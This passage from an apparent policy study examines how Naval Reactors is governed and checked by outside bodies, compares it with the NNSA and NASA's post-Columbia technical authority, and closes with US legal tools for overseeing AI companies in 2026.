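The Navy post helps the Energy side in return. McKee could influence the military requirements for the whole Seawolf, and so had a say in what the Energy laboratories' reactor would have to do. Submarine officers on his staff advised the engineers on what a crew could manage at sea. By 2003 headquarters sometimes had a ship try a new procedure under controlled conditions before issuing it to the fleet. Without the Navy post, a civilian laboratory would have had to ask the Navy for a ship and a crew.

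Rickover's two posts were also useful abroad, because the AEC's staff had the technical standing to investigate a radiation leak and the Navy could get them aboard the ship. In May 1968 a Japanese monitoring boat picked up unusually high radiation readings near the submarine Swordfish in the port of Sasebo. The American ambassador asked for technical help, and three of Rickover's staff flew to Tokyo. A joint board of AEC and Navy personnel met the submarine at sea, read its records and questioned its officers and crew. They found no sign that it had released anything radioactive, but the readings were never explained. Japan suspended visits by nuclear ships until October.

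### Representatives at the shipyards

In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 6 to 20 of its own staff at each of the six shipyards. The leaders of these staffs came from headquarters and often returned to its highest posts.

In Rickover's time, a representative had to telephone him on set days, even with nothing to report, and send him a weekly letter. Assistants attached their own reports, which the representative could comment on but not reword. A representative could strike out a minor paragraph only if the words stayed legible. Rickover also barred his representatives and their families from socialising with contractors, because he feared they would come to accept the yard's excuses for delay.

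The representative told the yard what was wrong but not how to fix it. Rickover thought that an inspector who gave instructions took over the yard's job and relieved it of responsibility for the result.

Teams from headquarters and other yards also ran audits lasting several days. In a "vertical audit", they followed one complicated job from the first work order through drawings, tools and materials to the final test. They also sat in on the yard's own examinations. Duncan describes one in which a worker seeking promotion had to explain how he would respond if a hose burst and spilled slightly radioactive water in a dry dock. Rickover later asked how the auditors knew the yard had not put forward its best people. On the last day he went through the findings with the shipyard commander and told the civilian managers they were responsible, since the officers above them came and went.

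### Navy contractors that own their yards

The director has a say in who does nuclear work at the Navy's own shipyards, in Norfolk, Pearl Harbor, Portsmouth and Puget Sound, and may speak to any of those workers without going through the yard's management.

Electric Boat in Connecticut belongs to General Dynamics, and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia belongs to Huntington Ingalls Industries. Their employees are not government personnel, so the director's rights of concurrence and direct access do not extend to them. Section 5 would not cover them either, because it applies to work for the Department of Energy and these companies build ships for the Navy.

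The director's authority over reactor work still applies at a company's shipyard, because section 7 covers the construction, inspection and testing of propulsion plants and isn't limited to the Navy's own yards. But, as at the laboratories, that authority binds the company only through a contract, so Navy officials have to write the director's specifications and the inspectors' right to enter into the shipbuilding contract.

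The director shares control of that contract with other officials. By 2003, the Program Executive Officer for Submarines, who reported to an assistant secretary of the Navy, was responsible for buying new submarines. A dispute over the price or delivery date of a whole submarine therefore involves people outside Naval Reactors, even when the cause is in the reactor compartment.

If an inspector finds a faulty weld on a reactor pipe at Norfolk, the director can take the matter to the shipyard commander, a naval officer who has to follow the director's technical standards. The government pays for the repair in any case. At Electric Boat, the inspector can report that the weld does not meet the specification, and the company has to correct it under the contract. If the inspector also tells the welders to use a different method, the company might argue that the government has changed the job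 and owes it more money.

Audits at private yards reflected this risk. According to Duncan, the auditors applied the same technical standards everywhere, but at private yards they avoided wording recommendations in ways that might seem to modify the contract, relieve the company of responsibility or support a later financial claim. They had good reason to be careful, because the companies had long fought Rickover over such claims.

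The government also cannot replace a shipbuilder the way it can replace the company that runs Bettis and Knolls. If the Navy ended its contract with Newport News, the company would keep the docks, cranes and workforce. McKee noted that only one of the two private yards built aircraft carriers. He found Newport News "not easy to work with" and thought it took too long to overhaul missile submarines. As director he could reject poor reactor work, but section 7 gave him no power to make the company hire more people or put his submarines ahead of its other jobs.

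Naval Reactors makes up for some of this weakness by having a separate contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buy the major components of the propulsion plant from specialist manufacturers and check their quality. The shipbuilder therefore has little opportunity to save money by substituting a cheaper reactor pump.

Rickover also had leverage over shipbuilders because he controlled permission to start a new reactor, and a builder could not complete a nuclear ship's sea trials without that permission. Withholding it would also have delayed a ship that the Navy wanted. The builder could in turn put pressure on the Navy by withholding a finished ship in a dispute over claims.

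## Who regulates Naval Reactors and who can check it

Sections 5(c) and 8(a) of the 1982 order (Reagan Library text) make the director responsible for building the Navy's reactors and for writing and enforcing their safety rules.

Naval Reactors headquarters approves a reactor's design, is responsible for delivering the reactor on time, and decides whether it is safe enough. Congress ended a similar arrangement for civilian power when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, but Naval Reactors kept its combined role.

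The director can use this power to set stricter limits than other regulators do. In 1991, the federal limit on a worker's radiation dose was 5 rem a year, but Naval Reactors limited its own workers to 2 rem. The order does not require the lower limit, so a later director could apparently raise it without asking anyone outside the program.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress uses its control of funding to keep the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, from licensing Naval Reactors' Department of Energy facilities. 10 U.S.C. 6106, *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025), bars the use of federal funds for "any purpose related to licensing" of the department's defence facilities by the commission. Even if the commission thought it had jurisdiction over a prototype reactor, it could not pay its staff to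 process an application. The rule, which also covers the weapons plants, dates from 1980, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, before the 1982 order.

Section 110 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers the Navy's ships, which section 6106 does not mention. Under section 110, the Defense Department and its contractors need no licence for a reactor that the President has authorised the department to acquire for military purposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does license the private factories in Virginia and Tennessee that make naval reactor fuel.

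Neither law stops the director from asking the commission for advice, and directors have often done so. In a review of the laboratories and prototype sites, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 1991) found that the commission or its predecessors had looked at the design of every prototype. In one case the commission was concerned about how much radiation a prototype might release in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered changes to the plant.

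In another case, a prototype in Idaho did not directly meet the commission's rules on where to put a reactor. Those rules are based on an accident that releases 15 percent of the radioactive products in the fuel, which would have put the dose at the site boundary over the limit. The commission accepted the site anyway because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate.

The laboratories also use the commission's warnings about faulty equipment in civilian plants. Between January 1988 and August 1990, Bettis checked 360 of these warnings and found 30 that applied to its reactors. But the commission cannot shut down a naval reactor, and it reviews only what the director chooses to send.

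### The safety board and the department's own rules

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that inspects the Department of Energy's weapons sites and gives the Secretary recommendations for improvement. The definition of the facilities the board oversees, in 42 U.S.C. 2286g as printed by GovInfo, leaves out "any facility or activity covered by Executive Order No. 12344". The board can therefore inspect a plutonium building at Los Alamos, but not a laboratory at Bettis that handles irradiated fuel.

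A 2000 law that compensates nuclear workers for certain illnesses also excludes buildings and operations covered by the 1982 order from its definition of a Department of Energy facility. Someone who fell ill after working only at such a site apparently cannot claim as an employee of a department facility.

The Department of Energy's own rules on nuclear safety, radiation protection and worker safety (10 CFR parts 830, 835 and 851) exempt work under the authority of the director of Naval Reactors. Department orders often include a standard paragraph that lets the director decide how to apply them to naval work.

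### The Environmental Protection Agency and the states

Environmental regulators have much more access. The main federal laws on hazardous waste, water pollution and air pollution require federal agencies to follow federal and state rules much as private companies must. These laws contain no exception for the 1982 order, though the President can exempt a particular site when the national interest requires it.

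Their authority over radioactive material is narrower. The hazardous waste law excludes nuclear material that the Atomic Energy Act regulates, and in *Train v. Colorado Public Interest Research Group* (1976) the Supreme Court read the water pollution law the same way. For example, Pennsylvania can cite Bettis for solvents in the groundwater but cannot use those laws to limit the fuel residue in Bettis's wastewater. The Clean Air Act does cover radioactive emissions.

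In 1991 GAO described this access as recent, after a long period when Naval Reactors had been exempt from most outside oversight. It counted the inspections over about two and a half years from January 1988:

| Site | Inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knolls and West Milton, New York | 7 by the Environmental Protection Agency, some jointly with the state | 2 deficiencies |
| Knolls and West Milton, New York | 24 by the state's environmental department | Nothing reportable |
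| Windsor, Connecticut | 2 by the Environmental Protection Agency | 1 violation |
| Bettis, Pennsylvania | 5 by federal and state inspectors | 1 notice of violation |
| Idaho prototype site | 3 by federal inspectors, one jointly with the state | No enforcement action |

The notice at Bettis, from July 1990, concerned groundwater that old waste had polluted. The state did not object to the laboratory's current practices.

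Environmental law also applies to the ships when the Navy scraps them. GAO reported in 1992 that shipyard workers had unexpectedly found large amounts of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in a submarine they were taking apart. At the time, outside regulators were reviewing the Navy's plan for disposing of old reactor compartments.

### Idaho's settlement on spent fuel

Idaho has more power over Naval Reactors than any other state because the program sends its spent fuel there. The state did not want to store the fuel permanently. Lawsuits over the shipments began in 1991, and in 1993 a federal judge stopped the shipments until the Department of Energy had studied their environmental effects. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, the Navy then began running out of space for spent fuel at its shipyards, which threatened its ability to remove fuel from ships.

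Both sides settled on October 16, 1995. The director, Admiral Bruce DeMars, signed the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement* (1995) along with officials from both departments and the state, and it became a court order. The Navy soon needed different terms because its fuel has to cool in water for years, which did not fit a 2023 deadline for emptying the pools (Department of Energy, *Explaining Idaho's Unique Settlement Agreement*). A later director, Admiral Kirkland Donald, signed the Department of Energy's *Addendum to 1995 Settlement Agreement* in 2008.

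| Subject | 1995 settlement | 2008 addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Naval shipments | An average of 20 a year from 2001; no more than 575 shipments and 55 metric tons through 2035 | An average of 20 a year after 2035 |
| Naval fuel in Idaho after January 1, 2035 | None, except fuel kept for testing | Up to 9 metric tons, all of it arriving in 2026 or later, plus 750 kilograms for comparison with new designs |
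| Storage in water pools | All fuel out by the end of 2023 | Fuel arriving after January 1, 2017 may stay for six years; older fuel out by January 1, 2023 |
| Daily payment | $60,000 if fuel remains after the 2035 deadline | $60,000 for missing a pool deadline |

If the Navy breaks its commitments, its shipments stop until Idaho is satisfied or the court finds that the Navy has complied. The halt matters far more than the daily payment, because a long one would leave ships waiting for new fuel. A full year of payments at $60,000 a day would total about $22 million, roughly 1 percent of what Congress gave the Energy side of Naval Reactors for 2026, and the government owes the money only if Congress provides it. The Spokesman-Review reported in 1995 that Governor Philip Batt had wanted $100,000 a day, adjusted for inflation.

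Idaho has shown that it will refuse shipments. In late 2014 the Department of Energy asked to bring in small amounts of commercial spent fuel for research. The state refused because the department had missed the settlement's 2012 deadline for treating liquid waste, according to the Idaho National Laboratory. The Idaho Governor's Office later announced that the two sides had agreed on a way to resolve this and other breaches. Naval shipments were not at risk, because the settlement provides separate penalties for the department and the Navy.

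In return, Idaho promised to defend the federal environmental study against other challengers. If any court blocks naval shipments, the federal government's duties under the 1995 agreement are suspended until the block ends. Idaho therefore has a reason not to help an environmental group stop the shipments.

The hardest deadline is January 1, 2035. Naval fuel that reached Idaho before 2026 must leave the state by then, except for fuel kept for testing and comparison, but the United States has no permanent repository to receive it.

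### Congress and its auditors

Congress can check the director each year through the budget. For both 2024 and 2025, it required Naval Reactors to transfer $92.8 million to the Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025). The money paid for operating the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, which tests materials for naval reactors but belongs to the Office of Nuclear Energy. Nothing in the 1982 order lets the director block such a decision.

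Congressional committees can also question the director at hearings and have auditors investigate. In 1980 the General Accounting Office looked into 17 safety allegations by two former instructors at the Windsor training site, including claims of leaking valves and exposure to asbestos dust (GAO, 1980).

The larger review followed in August 1989. Representative Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee on the environment and energy, requested it after allegations about radiation exposure, reactor safety, asbestos and waste, mainly at Knolls. He also asked whether Naval Reactors was classifying documents to hide embarrassing problems.

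### The 1991 safety review

The auditors worked from January 1990 to February 1991. They wrote to more than 4,000 people at Knolls and invited them to report problems outside working hours. Their own nuclear engineer studied the reactor designs, and they measured radiation in places where employees had alleged contamination.

GAO found no basis for the claims of unsafe conditions. Exposure records going back to 1967 showed no worker over the federal limit, and none over the program's own lower limit since 1984. None of the more than 1,700 incident reports on the prototypes described an accident that damaged fuel. All 57 air samples tested negative for asbestos, although the auditors saw some exposed asbestos on pipes and elsewhere.

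The records had flaws. The auditors examined 16 incidents at Bettis in which workers might have taken radioactive material into their bodies. No worker had done so, but Naval Reactors reviewed five of the incidents and raised the workers' recorded external doses. Old waste was a larger problem. Before 1978, Knolls buried about 90 cubic feet of chemicals a year near the laboratory, and Bettis had identified 68 potentially hazardous areas at its Idaho site.

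The program's internal inspections impressed the auditors. The field offices carried out 919 formal audits in three years. In one month of 1989, inspectors at the Idaho site recorded 199 radiological faults, almost all minor. Contractor officials said they deliberately pursued small faults to prevent large ones. However, all these inspectors worked for Naval Reactors or its contractors, as do the headquarters staff who examine prototype crews.

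The auditors read thousands of classified documents and questioned the classification of 11. Naval Reactors agreed that six did not need to be classified. One of the 11 described a crane that had rolled ten feet in high winds, and another described a worker who got a mild shock from a vending machine. Reports on chemical spills and contamination were unclassified, which is evidence against a policy of hiding bad news. The auditors did not pick the documents at random, so the figures do not show how common the mistakes were.

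The review made no recommendations. GAO had appeared before Congress many times to describe the department's problems, but when it presented these findings that April, it called Naval Reactors "a positive program in DOE" (GAO, 1991). The review is good evidence about the laboratories and prototypes at the time, because the auditors had full access and took some of their own measurements. They did not review the safety of reactors at sea.

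### Cost and schedule

Recent audits have been less favorable on cost. The new spent fuel building in Idaho was supposed to cost $1.687 billion and open in June 2025. By that month, the estimate had risen to $4.533 billion, with completion in September 2031. The increase of about $2.8 billion is large even for the NNSA. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that the agency's 16 other major projects at the same stage were over budget by a total of $4.8 billion.

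The auditors described the causes of delays and rising costs for those other projects. They left Naval Reactors out of the main review because it is not directly subject to the department's order on managing large projects and does not report detailed data to the department's project database. GAO notes that Naval Reactors follows its own similar procedures. The spent fuel building appears only in an appendix, as one row of costs and dates. A committee can still ask for a separate audit of a naval project, but the routine comparison with other NNSA projects is much less detailed.

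Cleaning up old sites has gone better since the director brought in the Department of Energy's Office of Environmental Management. In 2019 Naval Reactors agreed that the office would demolish its disused buildings and prototypes. Naval Reactors still pays for the work and remains responsible for the liabilities. The cleanup office expects a cost of about $1 billion for work that Naval Reactors had earlier estimated at $5.8 billion, adjusted for inflation. Officials told GAO that Naval Reactors would have needed more than a century at its previous rate of funding. The cleanup office plans to finish by 2035.

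The first completed job, demolishing a submarine prototype in Idaho, cost about $117 million, compared with an estimate of $870 million. Part of that gap may come from the estimate, which officials described as an upper limit and only a general reference point. They credited most of the expected savings to the cleanup office's experienced contractors. But they also said Naval Reactors had applied the strict controls of a working plant to buildings it was about to demolish, sometimes removing individual sources of radioactivity first. No outside regulator had required this, and for decades nobody outside the program had made Naval Reactors justify the expense.

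### The argument over self-regulation

Admiral Henry Chiles, a retired submariner who had led US Strategic Command, defended the arrangement before the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 1999. In testimony that Bowman later quoted, Chiles called it "crucial" that Naval Reactors stay outside the Defense Department so that it could keep regulating.

His concern makes sense if the main threat to safety is pressure from the fleet. Suppose the Navy urgently needs a submarine and the director thinks its reactor needs another month of repairs. If Naval Reactors belonged only to the Defense Department, everyone above the director would also be responsible for getting the submarine to sea. The director's post in the Energy Department adds a superior who isn't responsible for running the fleet.

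Supporters can also point to Naval Reactors' expertise. In 1991 about 300 engineers at its headquarters and field offices reviewed reactor designs and modifications, mainly for safety. A separate regulator would have to recruit people with similar knowledge and security clearances, and many of the best candidates would come from Naval Reactors.

Critics object that the director judges the program's own designs, an issue Chiles did not address. A director who has promised Congress a new submarine reactor by a certain date also decides whether its safety analysis is good enough. Leaving the Defense Department out of the decision does not remove that conflict. Because so much of the analysis is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell how the director resolved the conflict. GAO concluded that secrecy had added to public mistrust, especially around Knolls.

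The 1991 findings weaken the claim that self-regulation had led to dangerous conditions, and the cleanup work suggests that Naval Reactors is at least as likely to be too strict as too lax. Neither shows that a builder can safely do without an outside regulator, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had helped to find and fix weaknesses in the prototypes. The commission's reviews were voluntary, but Congress could require the director to submit every new reactor design to it for a classified opinion and still leave the final decision to the director.

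## Attempts to copy the arrangement at the weapons laboratories and at NASA

Rickover had run Naval Reactors for 33 years before the 1982 order, so the order's contribution to the program cannot be judged from the program's record alone. Two other organisations that adopted only part of the arrangement provide some evidence. In 1999 Congress gave the nuclear weapons laboratories a separate agency with its own statute and chain of command. After 2003 NASA set up an independent technical authority modelled partly on Naval Reactors.

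### What the Rudman panel proposed

In March 1999, amid reports that China had obtained secret American warhead designs, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Rudman, who chaired the board, led a four-member panel that reported in June.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) blamed the structure of the Department of Energy and the attitudes of its staff. The Sandia laboratory had answered to nine security offices. Senior officials usually answered "It depends" when the panel asked whom they reported to. Energy Secretaries stayed about two and a half years on average, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for the Secretary behind it to leave.

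The panel offered Congress a choice between a wholly independent agency and a semi-autonomous one inside the Department of Energy. The head of the semi-autonomous agency would be an Under Secretary and report only to the Secretary. The head would serve at least five years, on a schedule that did not match presidential elections, and only the President could remove them. The agency would have its own lawyers, comptroller, personnel office and budget line. Only Congress could change its mission or functions.

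Parts of this proposal resemble the 1982 order, but the panel named other models for the semi-autonomous version, such as the National Security Agency in the Defense Department. The panel also used "dual-hatted" in a weaker sense, because both of the new director's posts would be in the Department of Energy, under the same Secretary, whereas the director of Naval Reactors has superiors in two departments.

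Rudman presented the findings to four Senate committees on June 22, 1999. According to the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on DOE* (2000), he advised leaving Naval Reactors' structure alone, including a director who was "both a four-star admiral and a part of DOE". He did not propose a similar joint post for the weapons laboratories, which his panel had insisted should never come under the Defense Department.

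Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told the committees that he could accept an Under Secretary for nuclear weapons but not a separate agency with its own general counsel and comptroller, which he thought would undermine his authority. He also argued that separating the weapons laboratories would not protect the plutonium and classified research at the department's other sites. Rudman answered that without a separate agency, a later Secretary could undo whatever Richardson arranged.

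### What the 1999 act gave the weapons side

Congress chose the semi-autonomous version. The act requires the NNSA's Administrator to have a background in national security, management and relevant technical fields. It protects the agency's staff and contractors from orders by officials outside the agency, and it requires the President's budget to list the agency's money separately from the rest of the department's.

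The 1999 act left out the five-year term. It also gave the weapons side no list of duties comparable to the one that the 1982 order requires two Secretaries to assign to one person. The Administrator has no post in the Defense Department, which sets the military requirements for warheads. The two departments coordinate through a joint body, the Nuclear Weapons Council, but no member runs both departments' share of the work.

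If an Energy Secretary wanted to delay a warhead project to pay for something else, the Administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration could object, but the Administrator's only superior below the President would be that same Secretary. In a similar dispute over a reactor, the director of Naval Reactors could ask the Chief of Naval Operations and the Secretary of the Navy for help.

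### Officials with two jobs

Clinton signed the 1999 act but objected to how it separated the new agency from the department. In his signing statement, he told Richardson to perform the Administrator's duties until further notice and, as far as the law allowed, to assign department officials to concurrent posts in the agency.

Richardson made General Eugene Habiger, whom he had just hired as the department's security chief, the new agency's security chief as well. The act barred officials outside the agency from directing its staff, but Habiger could give them orders in his agency post while answering to the Secretary in his departmental one.

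Dual-hatting therefore had the opposite effect at the NNSA to its effect at Naval Reactors. The Naval Reactors director's two posts keep two departments' work under one person, while the second post held by NNSA officials brought them back under the department from which Congress had tried to separate them. One argument for Richardson's approach was that a single security chief could set the same rules for every site.

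Congress responded in October 2000 with two laws, three days apart, that added the current limits on reorganising the agency and on holding posts both inside and outside it. Anyone who held a post inside the agency and another outside it would lose the pay for both, except the Administrator and the director of Naval Reactors.

The later law also closed a gap in the chain of command. According to the notes to the Code on GovInfo, the original rule protected the agency's employees only while they carried out its functions. A department official could have claimed that a task belonged to the department. Congress removed that limit, so the protection now covers everything the employees do.

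The same law gave the first Administrator, General John Gordon, a three-year term and allowed his removal only for cause. Gordon left after about two years for a job at the White House. The provision applied only to the first Administrator, and his successors have had no fixed term.

### The 2014 finding that the model had failed

Security failures continued under the new agency. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at its Tennessee uranium plant and reached the building that stores the uranium.

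The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2013 created an advisory panel on the management of the National Nuclear Security Administration. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had led US Strategic Command. They gave their first findings to a House subcommittee in March 2014. In the hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Report of the Advisory Panel* (2015), Augustine says that the semi-autonomous agency, "as implemented", had failed. He says it had lost the Defense Department's trust that it could deliver weapons and buildings on schedule and on budget.

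Mies traced much of the trouble to national leaders, who had paid less attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. Inside the agency, he said, too many people could stop essential work, and others often overturned the decisions of those responsible for a job. The government had once treated the companies that ran the laboratories as trusted partners, but now checked them transaction by transaction. The Energy and Defense departments also lacked a joint plan for nuclear weapons that they could afford and carry out.

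The 1982 order addresses several of these problems at Naval Reactors, where one person makes the technical decisions and plans for both departments. In the same testimony, Augustine praised Naval Reactors for "world-class performance". Naval Reactors is the closest available comparison for the weapons work, because both are in the NNSA and under the same Secretary but have different legal arrangements. The comparison is still loose, because the panel was investigating the weapons work and gave Naval Reactors only one sentence. Mies had also spent his career in nuclear submarines, so he was not a detached judge of the program that trained him.

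Augustine himself called the problems behind the failure "cultural more than organizational" and described reorganisation as the easy part of the remedy. Representative Mac Thornberry, who had helped to create the agency, also doubted that more autonomy would help. *Governance Panel to Congress* (Schneider and Jacobson, 2014) quotes him asking, "How do you legislate cultural or leadership focus?" The Rudman panel had made a similar point in 1999, writing that the staff's attitudes would protect secrets better than laws or management charts.

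The final report followed in November 2014 and recommended moving the NNSA back under the Department of Energy (Jacobson, 2014, *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE*). Rudman had wanted to protect the laboratories from the department, but fifteen years later Augustine and Mies concluded that semi-autonomy had produced duplicate offices and confused authority. Congress did not adopt the recommendation, and the NNSA remains semi-autonomous.

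### Later assessments of the agency

A panel organised by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, followed the agency's reforms from 2016 to 2020. Its *Report 3 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2019) found that relations with the Defense Department had improved since 2014 and were working well. It also noted that no major disagreement, missed delivery or shortage of money had recently tested them.

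Its last report, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), credited the agency with several steps towards reform. But it criticized the many inspections, audits and data requests that the laboratories faced, because nobody had systematically weighed their burden against their value. The trade publication Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported that the panel also returned to the idea of a fixed term for the Administrator. The panel did not choose a length, but pointed to the 2014 recommendation.

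Large construction projects remain a weakness. Naval Reactors' spent fuel building in Idaho is also far over budget, despite the director's stronger legal position.

### What the Columbia board took from Naval Reactors

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance matter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

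After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission had also called for a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created an office at headquarters but did not give its head that authority. Safety staff at the field centers still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Starting in 1996, NASA moved much of the safety work to a private company under a new contract and dropped tens of thousands of required government inspections.

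NASA was already studying the submarine force's safety methods before the Columbia accident. The board that investigated the accident compared NASA with Naval Reactors, with a separate Navy program to prevent flooding in submarines, and with the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. The board admired Naval Reactors for seeking dissenting opinions and recording the reason for every technical requirement. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people the lessons of the Challenger accident, while the board found that NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers.

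The board's main lesson was that managers responsible for cost and schedule should not also decide when to waive a technical requirement. NASA's shuttle managers, who had to meet a budget and a launch schedule, also controlled engineering and safety decisions. The board wanted an independent technical authority to set the requirements and decide on every waiver. The authority would get its money directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

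This remedy follows only part of the Naval Reactors model. The board separated responsibility for setting safety rules from responsibility for delivering on time, while the 1982 order gives the director both. The board also overstated the director's job security when it described a "minimum eight-year term", since the two Secretaries can agree to end the term early.

### The technical authority NASA set up, and its revision

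By early 2005 NASA had made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. The chief engineer delegated the work to senior specialists called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a system or an engineering discipline. Program managers needed the relevant warrant holder's approval to waive a requirement.

This version did not last long. Michael Griffin became NASA's Administrator in April 2005, and the next year he moved most of the authority to the engineering departments at the field centers. NASA's 2007 management rules set out separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. The people who exercise them do not report to the program manager or depend on the program for their pay. If they disagree with the manager, each side can take the dispute up its own chain of command, as far as the Administrator.

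Griffin did not need new legislation to replace the warrant system after so short a trial, because the technical authority rested on NASA's internal rules rather than a statute.

In June 2006 the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might again break off its tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery returned safely in July. Their objection had reached the top of the agency, unlike the engineers' worries about Columbia. But the technical authority could not stop the launch, and Griffin, who made the final decision, was also responsible for NASA's schedule.

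NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after the Columbia accident and lost none, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The shuttle had failed twice in its first 113 flights, and even at that rate there was about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights in a row. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so any improvement was not due to the technical authority alone.

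### How the legal features compare

| Feature | Naval Reactors | NNSA weapons work | NASA's technical authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory charter | Yes; Congress froze the 1982 order in 1984 | Yes; the 1999 act | No; NASA's internal rules |
| One head in two departments | Yes | No | No |
| Term | Eight years, under the double-consent rule | None, except three years for the first Administrator | None |
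| Budget control | The director manages propulsion money from both departments | The Administrator manages a separate budget under the Secretary of Energy | Funding independent of the programs it checks, but no control over theirs |
| Technical approval | The director sets and enforces reactor standards | Divided among the agency, the laboratories and the Defense Department | Decides on waivers; the Administrator settles disputes |
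| Control of personnel | The director must agree to key appointments of people who run the plants | The Administrator manages federal staff; contractors hire laboratory staff | No say over who manages a program |

The weapons side of the NNSA has a statute but lacks Naval Reactors' joint post and long term of office. Its record therefore suggests that a statute and a protected chain of command are not enough, but it cannot show how the full arrangement would have performed there. NASA tried an even smaller part of the arrangement. Nobody can tell which feature matters most, because one organisation has all of them and the other two have only some.

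The order could not have caused Naval Reactors' early success, because Rickover sent the Nautilus to sea 27 years before it was issued and built most of the program's methods without it. It may have helped his successors keep those methods. The other two cases fit this role, since Griffin could rewrite NASA's version, which had no basis in statute, within about a year of taking office, and Richardson could get around the NNSA's separation until Congress closed the gaps in the statute.

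### Differences that have nothing to do with law

The weapons program was much larger and more varied than Naval Reactors. When Rudman's panel reported, it had about 34,000 contract employees at seven sites and a budget of $4.4 billion, compared with $0.7 billion for the Energy side of Naval Reactors. The weapons laboratories also do a great deal of other science, whereas Bettis and Knolls, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*, work "solely" on naval propulsion. A director who has spent a career on reactors can understand most of what those two laboratories do, but no Administrator could know seven weapons sites that well.

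Staff skill may matter as much as legal authority, because an official who cannot judge a contractor's calculation gains little from the right to reject it. Naval Reactors rotates its engineers between headquarters and the field, so the people who check a contractor's work have often done similar work themselves. NASA lost much of its ability to check contractors' work after the 1996 contract, when experienced engineers changed jobs and less experienced ones replaced them.

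Naval Reactors also has one customer, the Navy, which uses its product every day. When a reactor has a serious problem, the ship's captain reports it to the director. The NNSA serves the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and others, whose priorities can conflict. The country hopes never to use the NNSA's main product, nuclear weapons. When Augustine and Mies reported in 2014, the United States had not exploded one, even as a test, since 1992. Poor management of the weapons program could therefore go on for years before a customer noticed.

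## What United States law lets the government require of AI companies in 2026

Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to inspect AI companies or approve their products before release. Instead, officials rely on laws about exports, government purchasing, defence production and consumer protection.

The two companies most affected so far are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both train large AI models, which consist of huge sets of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the company's help. Most OpenAI and Anthropic customers use the models by sending requests over the internet to the company's computers, and never receive the weights.

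### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration had rejected AI oversight until then, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that the administration was considering an executive order on how to examine advanced models before release.

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, the cancellation followed phone calls from David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. One concern was that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Twelve days later, on June 2, President Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

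Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the order sets no waiting period before a public release.

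Trump cited no particular statute as his authority for the order. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to require permits without one. Section 3 of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later President could revoke the order, as Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order in January 2025.

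A company that declines to take part therefore breaks no law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it expressly does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, after their release. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration still refused to release information about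 it.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On June 12, Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two models it had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

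Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each customer's nationality. It had good reason not to guess, since a wilful violation of the export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

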